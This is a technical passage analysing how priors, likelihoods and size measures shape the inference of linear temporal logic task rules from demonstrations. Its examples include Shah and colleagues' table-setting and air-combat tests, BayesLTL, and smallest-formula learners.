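Over all four clauses the errors happen to nearly cancel, giving a factor of 16 instead of the actual 14.6. They don't cancel for redundant clauses. ¬b U a already requires the plate to arrive, so adding F a doesn't change which traces are acceptable, but it doubles the score with every demonstration. A full sequence of eight subtasks has 28 ordering clauses, although seven would define it if all the subtasks apply, so the likelihood favours long sequences under any of the three priors.

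The alternative, "complexity-independent" likelihood is 1 − ε for every formula the demonstration satisfies and ε for every formula it violates. It's the plain likelihood described earlier, with some tolerance for mistakes.

Both likelihoods use ε for violations, and its printed value needs interpretation:

$$\varepsilon = 4 \log 2 \times \left(|T| + |\Omega| + \tfrac{1}{2}|\Omega|(|\Omega|-1)\right)$$

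Here |T| is the number of possible constraints and |Ω| is the number of subtasks, so the bracket is the largest number of clauses a formula can have, written M below. For two subtasks and no constraints, M is 3 and ε is about 8.3, which is too large to be a probability but makes sense as a penalty on the log score. A satisfying demonstration adds at most M log 2 to the log score and a violation subtracts 4M log 2, which fits the stated aim of having one violation cancel four satisfying demonstrations. A violation therefore multiplies the score itself by 2⁻⁴ᴹ.

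Shah and colleagues give an example with two subtasks and two acceptable demonstrations, one in each order. The formula that requires both subtasks in any order has two clauses and fits both demonstrations, so its likelihood is 2² × 2² = 2⁴. Adding "first before second" gives a three-clause formula that fits only one demonstration, so its likelihood is 2³ × 2⁻¹² = 2⁻⁹. The sets-of-chains prior slightly favours that ordering over none (0.35 against 0.30), but the likelihood ratio of 2¹³ in favour of the unordered formula far outweighs this difference.

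The model uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves from one candidate formula to the next and visits each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. It always accepts a move to a more probable formula, and it accepts a move to a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of their posteriors. In this example, it would accept the added ordering about once in 7,000 proposals. Shah and colleagues draw 10,000 samples in each run and discard 100 as a warm-up.

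For a demonstration labelled "unacceptable", the complexity-based likelihood instead gives shorter formulas a slight advantage. Of the 2ᴺ combinations of true and false for N clauses, 2ᴺ − 1 violate the formula, so correctly rejecting the trace multiplies a formula's score by 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1). This factor is at most 2, for a single clause, and falls to about 1.001 for ten. Formulas that wrongly accept the trace are penalised through ε.

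### Why this prior prefers more clauses

Including each global or eventual clause with probability 0.8 makes the prior favour complex formulas, although people often expect a prior to favour simple ones. Each of these clauses is four times as likely to be in the formula as out of it. With five possible constraints and five subtasks, a formula with all ten clauses therefore has about a million times the prior probability of one with none, if the orderings are the same. The complexity-based likelihood also favours extra clauses, so apart from the ordering prior, only violations and negative examples count against them.

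This setting also limits inference under the complexity-independent likelihood. Suppose the true rule includes all nine global and eventual clauses in a task with five constraints and four subtasks. Every demonstration satisfies all nine, so this likelihood cannot distinguish the true set from a smaller one. The true set keeps its prior probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Under the complexity-based likelihood, five demonstrations raise the odds of including each clause from 4:1 to 128:1, and the probability of the true set to 93%.

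The choice of ordering prior can matter just as much when data are scarce. After one demonstration in the order plate, bowl, fork, with the complexity-based likelihood, the full sequence has a posterior probability of 56% under the sets-of-chains prior and 1% under the printed forest prior. Under the forest prior, having no ordering still has a probability of 59%. The rule a robot learns from a single demonstration would therefore depend on which prior the designer had picked.

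### The navigation scenarios

Shah and colleagues first tested the model on a simulated agent that visits points on a map and avoids threats. The five threats are in new random positions in each demonstration, and a point inside a threat's zone doesn't have to be visited. They measured success by dividing the number of clauses shared by the inferred and true formulas by the number that appear in either.

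The three scenarios differ mainly in how much order the task requires. The table gives the prior probability of the true ordering under each printed program, and also includes the table-setting task described below.

| Test | True ordering | One chain | Sets of chains | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | four points in a fixed sequence | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |
| Scenario 2 | points 1, 3, 5 in sequence; 2 and 4 free | 0 | 0.22% | 0.046% |
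| Scenario 3 | five points in any order | 0 | 0.81% | 21% |
| Dinner table | large plate, small plate, bowl in sequence; five pieces free | 0 | 0.0021% | 0.0043% |

The comparison of likelihoods described earlier used Scenario 1 with the one-chain prior, and the complexity-based likelihood recovered the full rule better. The other likelihood didn't narrow the posterior as demonstrations accumulated, as the 13% calculation would suggest. Shah and colleagues say the simple formulas it favoured have high prior probability, but under the 0.8 setting, an individual formula with fewer clauses has lower prior probability. In the nine-clause example, the formulas with fewer than nine clauses together hold 87% of the probability only because there are 511 of them.

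They then compared the other two priors on Scenario 1. With few demonstrations, the forest prior recovered more of the correct orders. With more demonstrations, the sets-of-chains prior recovered the exact rule, while the forest prior had not recovered every order after 30 demonstrations.

The early lead fits the claim that forests favour long chains, but it's hard to reconcile with the printed program, which gives the true sequence about 2,400 times less probability than the sets-of-chains program does. The failure at 30 demonstrations is also puzzling, because by then each ordering a formula omits lowers its likelihood by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, far more than any preference in the printed prior could offset. The correct sequence should have ranked first, so the search probably never reached it or rarely stayed there.

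The journal version's example draws each proposal from the prior. If the experiments did the same with the printed forest program, 10,000 draws would have only about a 6% chance of including the correct sequence of four points, whereas the sets-of-chains prior would produce it about 143 times. A sampler that alters one random choice at a time would do better. The prior thus affects the result through both the weight it gives each formula and the chance that the search finds that formula. A smaller N_new would explain the early lead but make the late failure even harder to explain, so neither reading accounts for both.

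In Scenario 2, with ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates under both priors whose support includes it. In Scenario 3, with the same number of demonstrations, the true formula was the MAP formula under both. The forest posterior contained more extra orders than the sets-of-chains posterior, even though the printed forest prior gives the correct answer, no ordering, about 26 times as much probability as the sets-of-chains prior does.

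Shah and colleagues conclude that enough data can outweigh a prior's biases. Scenarios 2 and 3 support this for orderings with nonzero probability, but the missing orders in Scenario 1 show that a finite search can hinder it. The evidence is also thin. In the published NIPS reviews of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), one reviewer objected that the paper reported only a single run of each experiment. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50, so repeated runs would have been slow but possible.

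Another of the NIPS reviewers asked why the model didn't combine the three priors into one, choosing each program with probability 1/3. This seems a good idea. The combined prior would admit any ordering that at least one program can produce, so a designer wouldn't risk picking a program whose support leaves out the true ordering. Each ordering would keep at least a third of its probability under the best of the three, which is a small loss compared with that risk.

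### Setting a real table

The real-world test used eight pieces: a large plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true rule had twelve clauses. One required participants to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, eight required them to place the pieces that the meal called for, and three required them to place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order, with one clause for each pair.

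With the sets-of-chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable candidates. The forest prior added ordering constraints, including the fork-before-spoon clause described earlier, which four of the 71 demonstrations violate.

Under the log-scale penalty, this clause should have lost. With one constraint and eight subtasks, M is 37 and ε is about 103. The 67 demonstrations that fit the clause add 67 log 2, or about 46, to the log score, but each of the four violations subtracts more than twice that.

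Two explanations seem possible. The code may have inserted the number 103 directly into the printed likelihood ratio, without treating it as a logarithm. On each of the four awkward demonstrations, the true formula would then score 2¹², or 4,096, and the formula with the fork clause would score 103, so adding the clause would lose a factor of about 40 each time. It would gain a factor of 2 from each of the other 67 demonstrations, which would far outweigh the loss. This reproduces the published result but defeats the stated purpose of ε. Alternatively, the penalty may apply once per demonstration, however many clauses the demonstration violates. If those four participants had also broken another clause in the formula, such as by reaching over the centrepiece, adding the fork clause would not have increased the penalty.

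The priors don't explain it either. Adding one ordered pair of otherwise free pieces to the true ordering multiplies the ordering's probability by 0.39 under the sets-of-chains prior and by 0.1 under the printed forest prior, so inference with the printed forest prior should have been less likely to add the fork rule. Together with Scenario 3 and the early lead in Scenario 1, this suggests that the forest program in the experiments differed from the one in the papers.

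Shah and colleagues regard extra orders as fairly harmless because a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly. But they also present the model as a way to judge whether an execution is acceptable, and using this rule to judge would mean rejecting four tables that people had set properly. Their overlap measure penalizes such errors only lightly. A formula with all twelve true clauses and one invented clause scores 12/13, or 92%, which is above the 90% similarity reported in the abstract.

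### Judging air-combat exercises

The extended version added a test with both acceptable and unacceptable examples. It used 24 simulated air battles of a type used to train combat pilots. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each battle met three objectives: air superiority, destruction of a target within a time window, and friendly losses of no more than 25%. The model had to predict these judgements from propositions such as "the assigned target was hit".

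Shah and colleagues split the battles into quarters and tested on each quarter in turn, after training on the other three. They scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Method | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Losses limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of chains | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Forests | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Transformer (a neural network) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

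The two priors differ on only one objective. Shah and colleagues suggest that the forest prior did worse there because it favors long chains, which led it to reject successful missions. With 24 battles, the difference could easily be due to chance.

When training included only successful missions, the transformer classified every mission as a success, while the formulas inferred with the sets-of-chains prior caught 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures on the three objectives. Without negative examples, nothing in training penalized the transformer for accepting every mission, whereas the Bayesian model's prior and complexity-based likelihood together favored strict rules.

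The same preference produced unrequested clauses. After training on all 24 battles, the model inferred a formula for limited losses that also required the strike aircraft to reach their target phase and release their weapons. These events often accompany low losses but aren't part of the objective. The formula for destroying the target required shooting down every hostile aircraft, which Shah and colleagues call seemingly unnecessary. A person reading the formula can spot and delete such clauses, which would be much harder with a neural network.

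### What later work kept and changed

Follow-up work mostly kept the template and the clause-count likelihood but changed other parts of the approach. In *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) studied how to act on the posterior. They defined four criteria for satisfying a distribution over formulas and showed how to convert the problem into a standard planning problem with rewards.

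A robot that tries to satisfy many candidate formulas at once can become needlessly rigid. In their 2020 work on interactive training, Shah and colleagues address this by having the robot ask the teacher for feedback. After two demonstrations, the robot performs the task in a way that has close to a 50% chance of being acceptable under its current posterior, and the teacher labels the result. In the table example, it might place the bowl without the plate. If the teacher accepts this, "plate before bowl" loses most of its probability.

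For their simulations, Shah and colleagues drew the true rules from the 2018 priors and ran 200 trials for each number of queries from one to six. Robots that asked questions ended up closer to the true rule than robots given the same number of examples as demonstrations only. The demonstration-only robots were about equally confident but more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations pushed them towards over-constrained formulas. The clause-count likelihood makes this likely, since it treats each repeat of a demonstration as new evidence for every clause that the first one satisfied.

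The simulations don't test what happens when a designer's prior is badly wrong, because the true rules came from the same priors. The user study is more informative about this. With two demonstrations and three queries, the MAP formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 participants who taught a task with every piece required, and one clause off for another four. In a second task, where the fork and knife were optional, it was exactly right for only two of six participants. All 27 robots still set the table correctly in their test runs.

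In 2023, Sobti, Shome and Kavraki extended the model to vary the environment, so that the teacher's demonstrations are more diverse and better distinguish between the remaining formulas. For example, if the spoon is sometimes the easiest piece to reach, the teacher is less likely to place the fork first every time, and the learner is less likely to mistake that habit for a rule.

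## How does a designer weight templates, propositions and the number of clauses?

The ordering priors get their probabilities from small random programs, so their designers never state directly how much they favour one kind of clause over another. In BayesLTL, the designer sets these preferences as numbers. *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) presents BayesLTL, which explains differences between two sets of traces, such as the plans of two competing systems, by looking for formulas that the traces in the first set satisfy and those in the second violate. If the first set contains acceptable executions and the second unacceptable ones, this is specification inference with labelled examples.

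### Seven templates, one per formula

BayesLTL uses these seven templates, with propositions p and q in the blanks:

| Template | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Global | G p | p holds throughout |
| Eventuality | F p | p holds at some point |
| At most once | G(p → (p W G ¬p)) | p holds during at most one unbroken stretch |
| Stability | F G p ∧ G(p → (p W G ¬p)) | p becomes true once and stays true |
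| Until | p U q | p holds until q does, and q does arrive |
| Response | G(p → X F q) | a q comes strictly after every p |
| Precedence | (q ∧ ¬p) R ¬p | a q comes strictly before any p |

The table uses two new operators. "Weak until", φ W ψ, is like U except that ψ need never hold if φ holds to the end. "Release", φ R ψ, requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step where φ also holds, or to the end if there is no such step.

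A formula can have several clauses, but they must all use the same template. For the table-setting task, BayesLTL can therefore return F b or F a ∧ F b (candidates f1 and f2), but not f3 or f4, which combine different templates. The response template also fits this task badly. The usual demonstration ∅, {a}, {a, b} violates G(a → X F b), because the plate is still in place at the last step and the bowl cannot follow at a later one.

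The one-template rule still leaves a large space. With 16 propositions, a one-blank template has 16 possible clauses and 2¹⁶ (65,536) sets of clauses. A two-blank template has 256 possible clauses, because the definition allows the same proposition in both blanks, and 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) sets.

### The three factors of the prior

The prior score of a formula is the product of three factors:

$$P(\varphi) = P(T) \times P(N) \times P(\{p\})$$

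P(T) is the weight of the template. A designer who expects safety rules can give "global" a higher weight than "until".

P(N), the prior on the number of clauses N, is a geometric distribution, which multiplies the score by a constant λ for each additional clause. Kim and colleagues set λ to 0.7 to favor short explanations and avoid long formulas that merely restate the traces.

Each proposition has a weight, and the weights add up to one. Each blank in a formula takes the weight of the proposition that fills it, and P({p}) is the average over all the blanks. Kim and colleagues give an example with weights of 5/10 for a, 4/10 for b and 1/10 for c. A formula with three two-blank clauses, filled with [a, b], [a, c] and [b, c], uses each proposition twice. The six weights add up to 20/10, so the average is 1/3.

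Averaging can give a longer formula a higher prior score than a shorter one, despite the penalty on length. With the same weights, F c has a proposition factor of 0.1. Adding the clause F a raises the average to 0.3, and multiplying by 0.7 for the extra clause gives 0.21, about twice the score of F c alone. A proposition that the designer weights as important may therefore end up attached to unrelated rules.

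The average also lets a formula include a proposition with weight zero. If a has weight 0.6 and c has weight zero, F a ∧ F c still has a proposition factor of 0.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights could restrict explanations to the propositions that matter most, but to exclude c, the designer has to remove it from the vocabulary.

Kim and colleagues describe the weights as how salient each proposition is in an application, and suggest favouring landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Landmarks are useful to mention in an explanation, but if the plans in both sets reach the same goal, "eventually" plus a landmark holds in all of them and cannot separate the sets. Kim's later thesis, *Plan summarization for decision support in human team planning* (2020), presents a measure of how interesting an LTL formula is to people. In his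 experiments, it matched people's intuitions better than an existing measure did. A measure like this could help set weights for explanations. But weights for inferring a task rule should reflect how likely each rule is to be correct, and an interesting rule may be unlikely.

### Why a penalty on each clause can still favour long formulas

With λ at 0.7 and equal proposition weights, each additional clause lowers a formula's score, but there are many more long formulas than short ones. The table shows the effect for a one-blank template and 16 equally weighted propositions, with the score of a one-clause formula set to 1.

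| Clauses | Formulas of this length | Score of each | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.7 | 84 |
| 4 | 1,820 | 0.343 | 624 |
| 6 | 8,008 | 0.168 | 1,346 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.082 | 1,060 |
| 12 | 1,820 | 0.020 | 36 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

An eight-clause formula has about a twelfth of the score of a one-clause formula, but there are so many more eight-clause formulas that their total score is higher, by 1,060 to 16. Normalizing the scores gives nearly the same distribution as including each of the 16 clauses independently with probability 0.7/1.7, or 41%, so the average formula has 6.6 clauses. One-clause formulas would have a higher total score than two-clause formulas only if λ were below 0.13.

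The averaging rule causes this. With equal weights, P({p}) is 1/16 for every formula, whatever its length. Given that a formula has eight clauses, the probabilities of the 12,870 ways to choose them should add up to one, but these averages add up to about 804.

The same problem affects the template weights. With equal weights, a one-clause "global" formula and a one-clause "until" formula have the same score. But there are so many more "until" formulas that their total score is about 10⁵⁵ times as high. Weighting "global" a thousand times as heavily as "until" changes the odds between two individual formulas, but hardly affects the odds between the two templates.

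Kim and colleagues also describe the prior as a procedure that generates a formula by drawing a template, then a number of clauses, then the propositions for each clause. This procedure gives a different distribution from the scoring rule. Each template gets the share its weight specifies, 30% of formulas have one clause, and the average is about 3.3 clauses. Formulas of the same length share that length's probability, so with equal weights a given one-clause formula is about 9,800 times as probable as a given eight-clause formula, compared with 12 times under the scoring rule. A designer who wants λ to control the length of formulas should use the generating procedure.

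### How the sampler searches

BayesLTL searches with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which the ordering model also uses. With probability 0.2, it proposes a new formula drawn from the prior. Otherwise, it keeps the template and proposes either adding a random clause or removing one, with equal probability.

The standard acceptance rule corrects for the number of ways to make each move. Suppose the current formula has one of the 16 possible clauses, and adding another wouldn't affect how well the formula fits the data. Adding a clause multiplies the score by 0.7, but there are 15 clauses to add and only two to remove on the way back, so the acceptance ratio is 0.7 × 15/2, or 5.25. Because this ratio is above one, the addition is always accepted if proposed, while the reverse move has only a 19% chance of acceptance. Ignoring fresh draws, the search therefore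 drifts towards longer formulas until it reaches six or seven clauses, where the total score in the table peaks.

If a formula perfectly separates the positive traces from the negative ones, adding any clause that holds in all the positive traces doesn't change that. Kim and colleagues give the example of F(holding_A) ∧ F(holding_B), which requires the robot to hold each of two blocks at some point. Adding "eventually, the earth is round" gives another perfect separator, but they point out that the extra clause lowers the formula's posterior probability.

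Each padded formula is less probable than the unpadded one, but together the padded formulas are far more probable. If ten padding clauses are available, there are 1,024 versions of the formula, and the unpadded one has only 0.5% of their total probability. Kim and colleagues kept 1,700 samples per run and took the most frequently visited formulas as their best estimates. Even if every sample were a version of this formula, the unpadded version would appear about eight times, and each of the ten versions with one extra clause about six times. There's a good chance that at least one of those ten would appear more often than the unpadded version by luck. Ranking the visited formulas by their calculated scores would avoid this problem.

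### The planning benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested BayesLTL on six domains from the International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, scheduling satellites and driving rovers. They used three problems from each domain, with 11 to 55 propositions, and 20 randomly generated true rules for each problem, for a total of 360 test cases. For each case, they had a planner produce 20 plans that obeyed the rule and 20 that broke it. They gave all the templates equal weight, and all the propositions equal weight.

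| Measure, averaged for each problem | BayesLTL | Random sample of 2,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the formulas found | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Number of separating formulas found | 3.1 to 114.5 | 0.7 to 3.7 |

Accuracy here is the share of the 40 traces that a formula classifies correctly. BayesLTL used the same traces to find the formula, so the figures measure fit rather than performance on new plans. BayesLTL took 1.2 to 4.7 seconds per case, and its output almost always included the true rule. Neider and Gavran's solver, which searches for a minimal formula, exceeded the five-minute limit in 202 of the 360 cases.

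The random sample was surprisingly accurate, and on the smallest problem it beat BayesLTL 0.97 to 0.94. BayesLTL had a clearer advantage in the number of separating formulas it found, but this number is hard to interpret because the total can include padded versions of the same rule. Kim and colleagues say finding a minimal set of explanations automatically remains an open problem.

To test robustness to noise, they swapped some of the traces between the two sets before inference and then measured accuracy on the original sets. With a quarter of the traces swapped, average accuracy stayed above 0.9. It fell sharply once they swapped more than 40%, as expected, since at 50% the labels carry no information about which traces obey the rule. The solver, which requires a formula that fits every trace, found no formula once the noise reached 10%.

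### Why the settings barely affected the results

Kim and colleagues report that a grid search over the settings barely changed their results, though they don't list the values they tried. This is reassuring for anyone choosing λ, but the labelled negative traces probably explain much of the stability.

The likelihood multiplies a formula's score by 0.99 for each trace it classifies correctly and by 0.01 for each one it gets wrong, so classifying one more trace correctly raises the score by a factor of 99. At λ = 0.7, twelve extra clauses lower the score by a factor of only 72, so the prior matters mostly when formulas classify the same number of traces correctly. The formula "true", for instance, accepts all 20 negative traces, which makes its likelihood lower than a perfect separator's by a factor of 99²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, and no sensible prior weight could offset that.

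Without the negative traces, the choice among formulas that hold in all 20 positive traces would depend on the prior alone, as in the table-setting example. The grid search therefore provides little reassurance for someone who has only acceptable demonstrations, which is common when robots learn from people.

The accuracy measure also does not capture some of the prior's influence. Several formulas often separated the sets equally well, so changing the weights could change which ranked first without changing the accuracy. Because Kim and colleagues generated every true rule from the seven templates, the benchmarks could not test what happens when the true rule lies outside the prior's support.

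### An air-combat rule outside the support

That happened in their last test, which used 24 simulated air battles, apparently the same ones as in Shah and colleagues' work. For air superiority, an expert labelled 16 as successes and 8 as failures. The traces had 15 propositions and lasted 11 steps on average.

Within a second, BayesLTL found ten formulas with an accuracy of 0.96, each of which misclassified one battle. One formula required friendly losses to stay below 25% throughout and the strike aircraft never to be shot. Another required losses to stay below 25% only until the strike aircraft released their weapons. The two rules are quite different, because the second permits any losses on the way home.

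Both formulas are equally accurate, so which one ranks higher depends on the version of the prior the designer uses. The first formula has two "global" clauses and the second has one "until" clause, so the scoring rule favours the second by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Under the version that draws formulas step by step, the first is one of 105 two-clause "global" formulas and the second is one of 225 one-clause "until" formulas, and the first is favoured by a factor of 1.5.

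However, no choice of weights could have produced a perfect formula. After discussing the results with the expert, Kim and colleagues concluded that the true rule needed to combine clauses from different templates, which BayesLTL does not allow.

Relaxing the restriction would have been fairly easy for short formulas. With 15 propositions, the seven templates produce 735 possible clauses. Of the 269,745 pairs of these clauses, 76,020 share a template, so allowing mixed pairs makes the search space for two-clause formulas about 3.5 times as large. The sampler would only need an extra move that adds a clause from another template.

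Mixing templates may not have been enough for a perfect fit. The model of Shah and colleagues mixes them, but its formula for air superiority had an F1 score of 0.959 on the battles used to infer it. The two models used different propositions and templates, so the true rule may have been outside the support of both priors. Shah and colleagues obtained a much lower score, 0.67, on held-out battles. Kim and colleagues report no held-out test for their ten formulas, so their 0.96 may also overstate how well those formulas would judge a new battle.

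## What does a preference for short formulas or small automata choose?

BayesLTL's prior penalises each clause of a formula. Many other methods penalise every symbol, and the simplest of them return the smallest formula that classifies the labelled traces correctly. This is MAP inference under a prior that favours smaller formulas. Which formula these methods return depends on the traces and on how the designer measures size.

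### The smallest formula as a MAP estimate

Stopping at the smallest formula that fits is MAP inference, as are other searches in a fixed order. The likelihood is 1 for a formula that classifies every trace correctly and 0 for any other. Among the formulas that fit, the posterior is proportional to the prior, so any prior that depends only on size and decreases with it selects a smallest formula, however steep the decrease.

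A simple code provides one such prior. The table-setting task needs eleven symbols: "true", the propositions a, b and c, four operators that take one argument (¬, X, F and G) and three that take two (∧, ∨ and U). The code puts each operator before its arguments, so F a ∧ F b becomes ∧ F a F b, and a reader can tell where the formula ends without brackets. If symbols are drawn at random, each with probability 1/11, until the formula is complete, a formula of size k has probability 11⁻ᵏ, and the probabilities of all formulas add up to one. Each symbol takes log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, so the smallest formula also has the shortest description length.

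| Candidate | Formula | Size | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 0.09 |
| f1 | F b | 2 | 0.008 |
| f2 | F a ∧ F b | 5 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| f3 | (¬b U a) ∧ F b | 7 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| f4 | f3 ∧ G ¬c | 11 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| f5 | a list of exactly the observed traces | 30 | 6 × 10⁻³² |

This prior heavily penalises f5, which the size principle alone would favour. But it also makes "true" about 26 billion times as probable as f4, the rule the teacher probably meant.

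A prior over formulas of every size cannot fall much more slowly with size than this. With these eleven symbols, the number of formulas grows nearly elevenfold with each symbol added to the length. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate of sevenfold growth in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, and the factor depends on how many operators and propositions the language has. If the prior only halved with each symbol, the total weight of all formulas of a given size would keep growing with the size, so the weights could not add up to one. A search for the MAP formula doesn't need them to, since it only compares formulas with each other, but statements such as "f4 has a 30% posterior probability" would have no meaning.

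Neider and Gavran's 2018 method looks for a formula of size 1, then size 2 and so on, and gives a constraint solver a separate problem for each size. For size n, the solver chooses the symbol at each of the formula's n nodes and the nodes that serve as its arguments. The problem also includes variables that record whether the subformula at each node holds at each step of each trace. Constraints make these truth values follow the meaning of the operators, and require the whole formula to hold at the first step of every positive trace and fail at the first step of every negative one. Ruling out every smaller size first can be slow. Raha and colleagues point out that finding the minimal formula is NP-hard even for very small fragments of LTL.

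### Trading errors against size

A single wrong label can force an exact learner to return a much larger formula. A more tolerant likelihood, like BayesLTL's, allows each label to be wrong with some probability ε. With the prior above, the log posterior is then, up to a constant,

$$\log P(\varphi \mid D) = -|\varphi|\,\log 11 \;-\; e(\varphi)\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

where |φ| is the size of the formula and e(φ) is the number of traces it misclassifies. If ε is 5%, each symbol costs 2.4 and each error costs 2.9. The rule f4 has nine more symbols than F b, so it has to correct at least eight of F b's errors to be worth its length. If F b misclassifies 6 of 20 traces and f4 misclassifies none, F b wins. With twice as many traces and 12 errors, f4 wins.

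With noisy data, the steepness of the prior matters because it determines how many errors an extra symbol must remove to justify its inclusion. Raha and colleagues avoid choosing this number by requiring the formula to misclassify at most a share ε of the positive traces and at most a share ε of the negative ones. If ε is 10%, a formula that wrongly accepts 6 of 10 negative traces fails, and so does one that wrongly accepts 12 of 20. Doubling the data at the same error rates doesn't change which formulas pass, but it can change which formula the posterior favors.

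Their algorithm does weigh size against accuracy during its search. It builds large formulas by joining small ones with "and" and "or", and at each stage it picks the five with the highest scores. A formula's score is the number of traces it classifies correctly divided by a quantity that grows with the square root of its size. They describe the square root as an empirical choice that reduces the importance of size. Even so, a formula of size 2 that classifies 14 of 20 traces correctly scores higher than a perfect formula of size 11. Doubling the data doubles both scores and leaves their order unchanged, so under this score more data never weakens the preference for small formulas.

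### Why acceptable examples alone give "true"

With acceptable examples alone, "true" always fits and no formula is smaller. Negative examples eliminate it, but they leave the learner free to pick any small formula that happens to separate the two groups. Take the usual demonstration ∅, {a}, {a, b}, and label four other traces as unacceptable:

- ∅, ∅, ∅ (an empty table)
- ∅, {b}, {b} (the bowl alone)
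- ∅, {b}, {a, b} (the bowl, then the plate)
- ∅, {a, c}, {a, b} (a collision while the plate goes down)

Among f1 to f4, only f4, which has size 11, classifies all five traces correctly. The formula X(a ∧ ¬c) also does so with size 5, and no smaller formula does. It requires the plate to be in place without a collision at the second step, but it ignores the bowl and permits collisions at every other step. More demonstrations with the original timing would never refute it, but one in which the plate goes down at the third step would.

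Roy and colleagues' repair for positive examples, which prefers strict formulas within a size bound, can also encode accidents of the demonstrator's timing. With a bound of 11, f4 is small enough, but the repair prefers a stricter formula, G ¬c ∧ (¬b U (a ∧ X b)), which also has size 11 and also accepts the demonstration. Every trace that this formula accepts satisfies f4, but it also requires the bowl to be in place one step after the plate is, which reduces the number of accepted three-step traces from 35 to 22.

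Another approach replaces size with a score for how well each part of a formula explains the trace. *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the user sets two discounts between 0 and 1. Each added operator multiplies the score by β, and each step of delay multiplies it by α. "Eventually" takes the score of its argument at the first step where the argument holds. "Always" adds up the scores at every step, and "or" averages the scores of its two sides.

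With α at 0.9, the rule G ¬c ("always no collision") scores (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)β, or 2.71β, on the usual demonstration, and F b scores 0.81β. The empty statement G(a ∨ ¬a) scores 1.36β², because only one side of the "or" holds at any step. The score therefore ranks an informative rule above a trivial one without any negative examples. But because the score adds up the steps, G G ¬c ("always always no collision") scores 5.23β², which is higher than the score of G ¬c whenever β is above 0.52, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

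### What counts as one unit of size?

So far, size has meant the number of nodes in a formula's syntax tree. Afzal and colleagues instead define it as the number of distinct sub-formulas, so a repeated sub-formula counts once. A designer can also leave F and G out of the language and write them with "until" (U). F b then becomes true U b, G a becomes ¬(true U ¬a), and G ¬c becomes ¬(true U c).

| Rule | Tree size | Repeated parts counted once | Tree size without F and G |
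|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| f2 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| f3 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| f4 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| G a | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The candidates f1 to f4 stay in the same order under all three measures, but some other pairs of formulas change order. For example, the usual demonstration satisfies both (¬c U a) ∧ (¬c U b), which forbids collisions until each piece is down, and F a ∧ F b ∧ ¬c, which requires both pieces and forbids a collision only at the first step. The first has a tree size of 9 and the second has 8, so a learner that counts tree nodes prefers the second. Counting the repeated ¬c once reduces the first to 7 and leaves the second at 8, so a learner that counts this way prefers the first.

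The choice of operators can change the answer even when the data and the definition of size stay the same. Suppose the plate is on the table from the start, and there are three labelled traces:

- {a}, {a}, {a, b} is acceptable: the plate stays and the bowl arrives.
- {a}, ∅, {a, b} is unacceptable: someone lifts the plate and puts it back.
- {a}, {a}, ∅ is unacceptable: someone removes the plate and the bowl never arrives.

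If G is a basic operator, the smallest formula that fits is G a, which has size 2 and means that the plate stays throughout. If the designer has to write "always" with "until", G a has size 5, and the smallest formula that fits is a U b, which has size 3 and means that the plate stays until the bowl arrives. Unlike G a, a U b lets someone take the plate away afterwards and rejects a table that never gets a bowl. Neither notation is more correct, but the choice between them determines which formula the robot learns.

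Many papers define F and G as abbreviations for longer formulas but treat them as single operators during the search, so a formula's size depends on which operators are available. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) compares its learner with one that has fewer operators, and says that comparing formula sizes between the two "makes little sense".

Adding a proposition has a similar effect to adding an operator. In *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026) learn rules with time limits by creating new propositions about delays and giving the expanded traces to an ordinary LTL learner. In their opening example, one new proposition stands for a nested condition with two limits of four time units each. The learner returns a formula that has size 3 with this proposition and size 6 when written out in full. A size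 penalty thus favours formulas that use concepts already named by the designer or an earlier stage of the program.

### Description length for automata

A rule can also take the form of a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as it reads a trace. It accepts the trace if it finishes in one of its accepting states. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, present a method called DISS that looks for the automaton φ with the lowest "energy":

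$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi)$$

Here size(φ) is the description length of the automaton, and h(φ) is its "surprise", the negative log probability of the demonstrations if the demonstrator was trying to satisfy φ. The posterior is proportional to exp(−U). With θ set to 1, as in the experiments, minimising the energy U is therefore MAP inference with a prior proportional to exp(−size(φ)).

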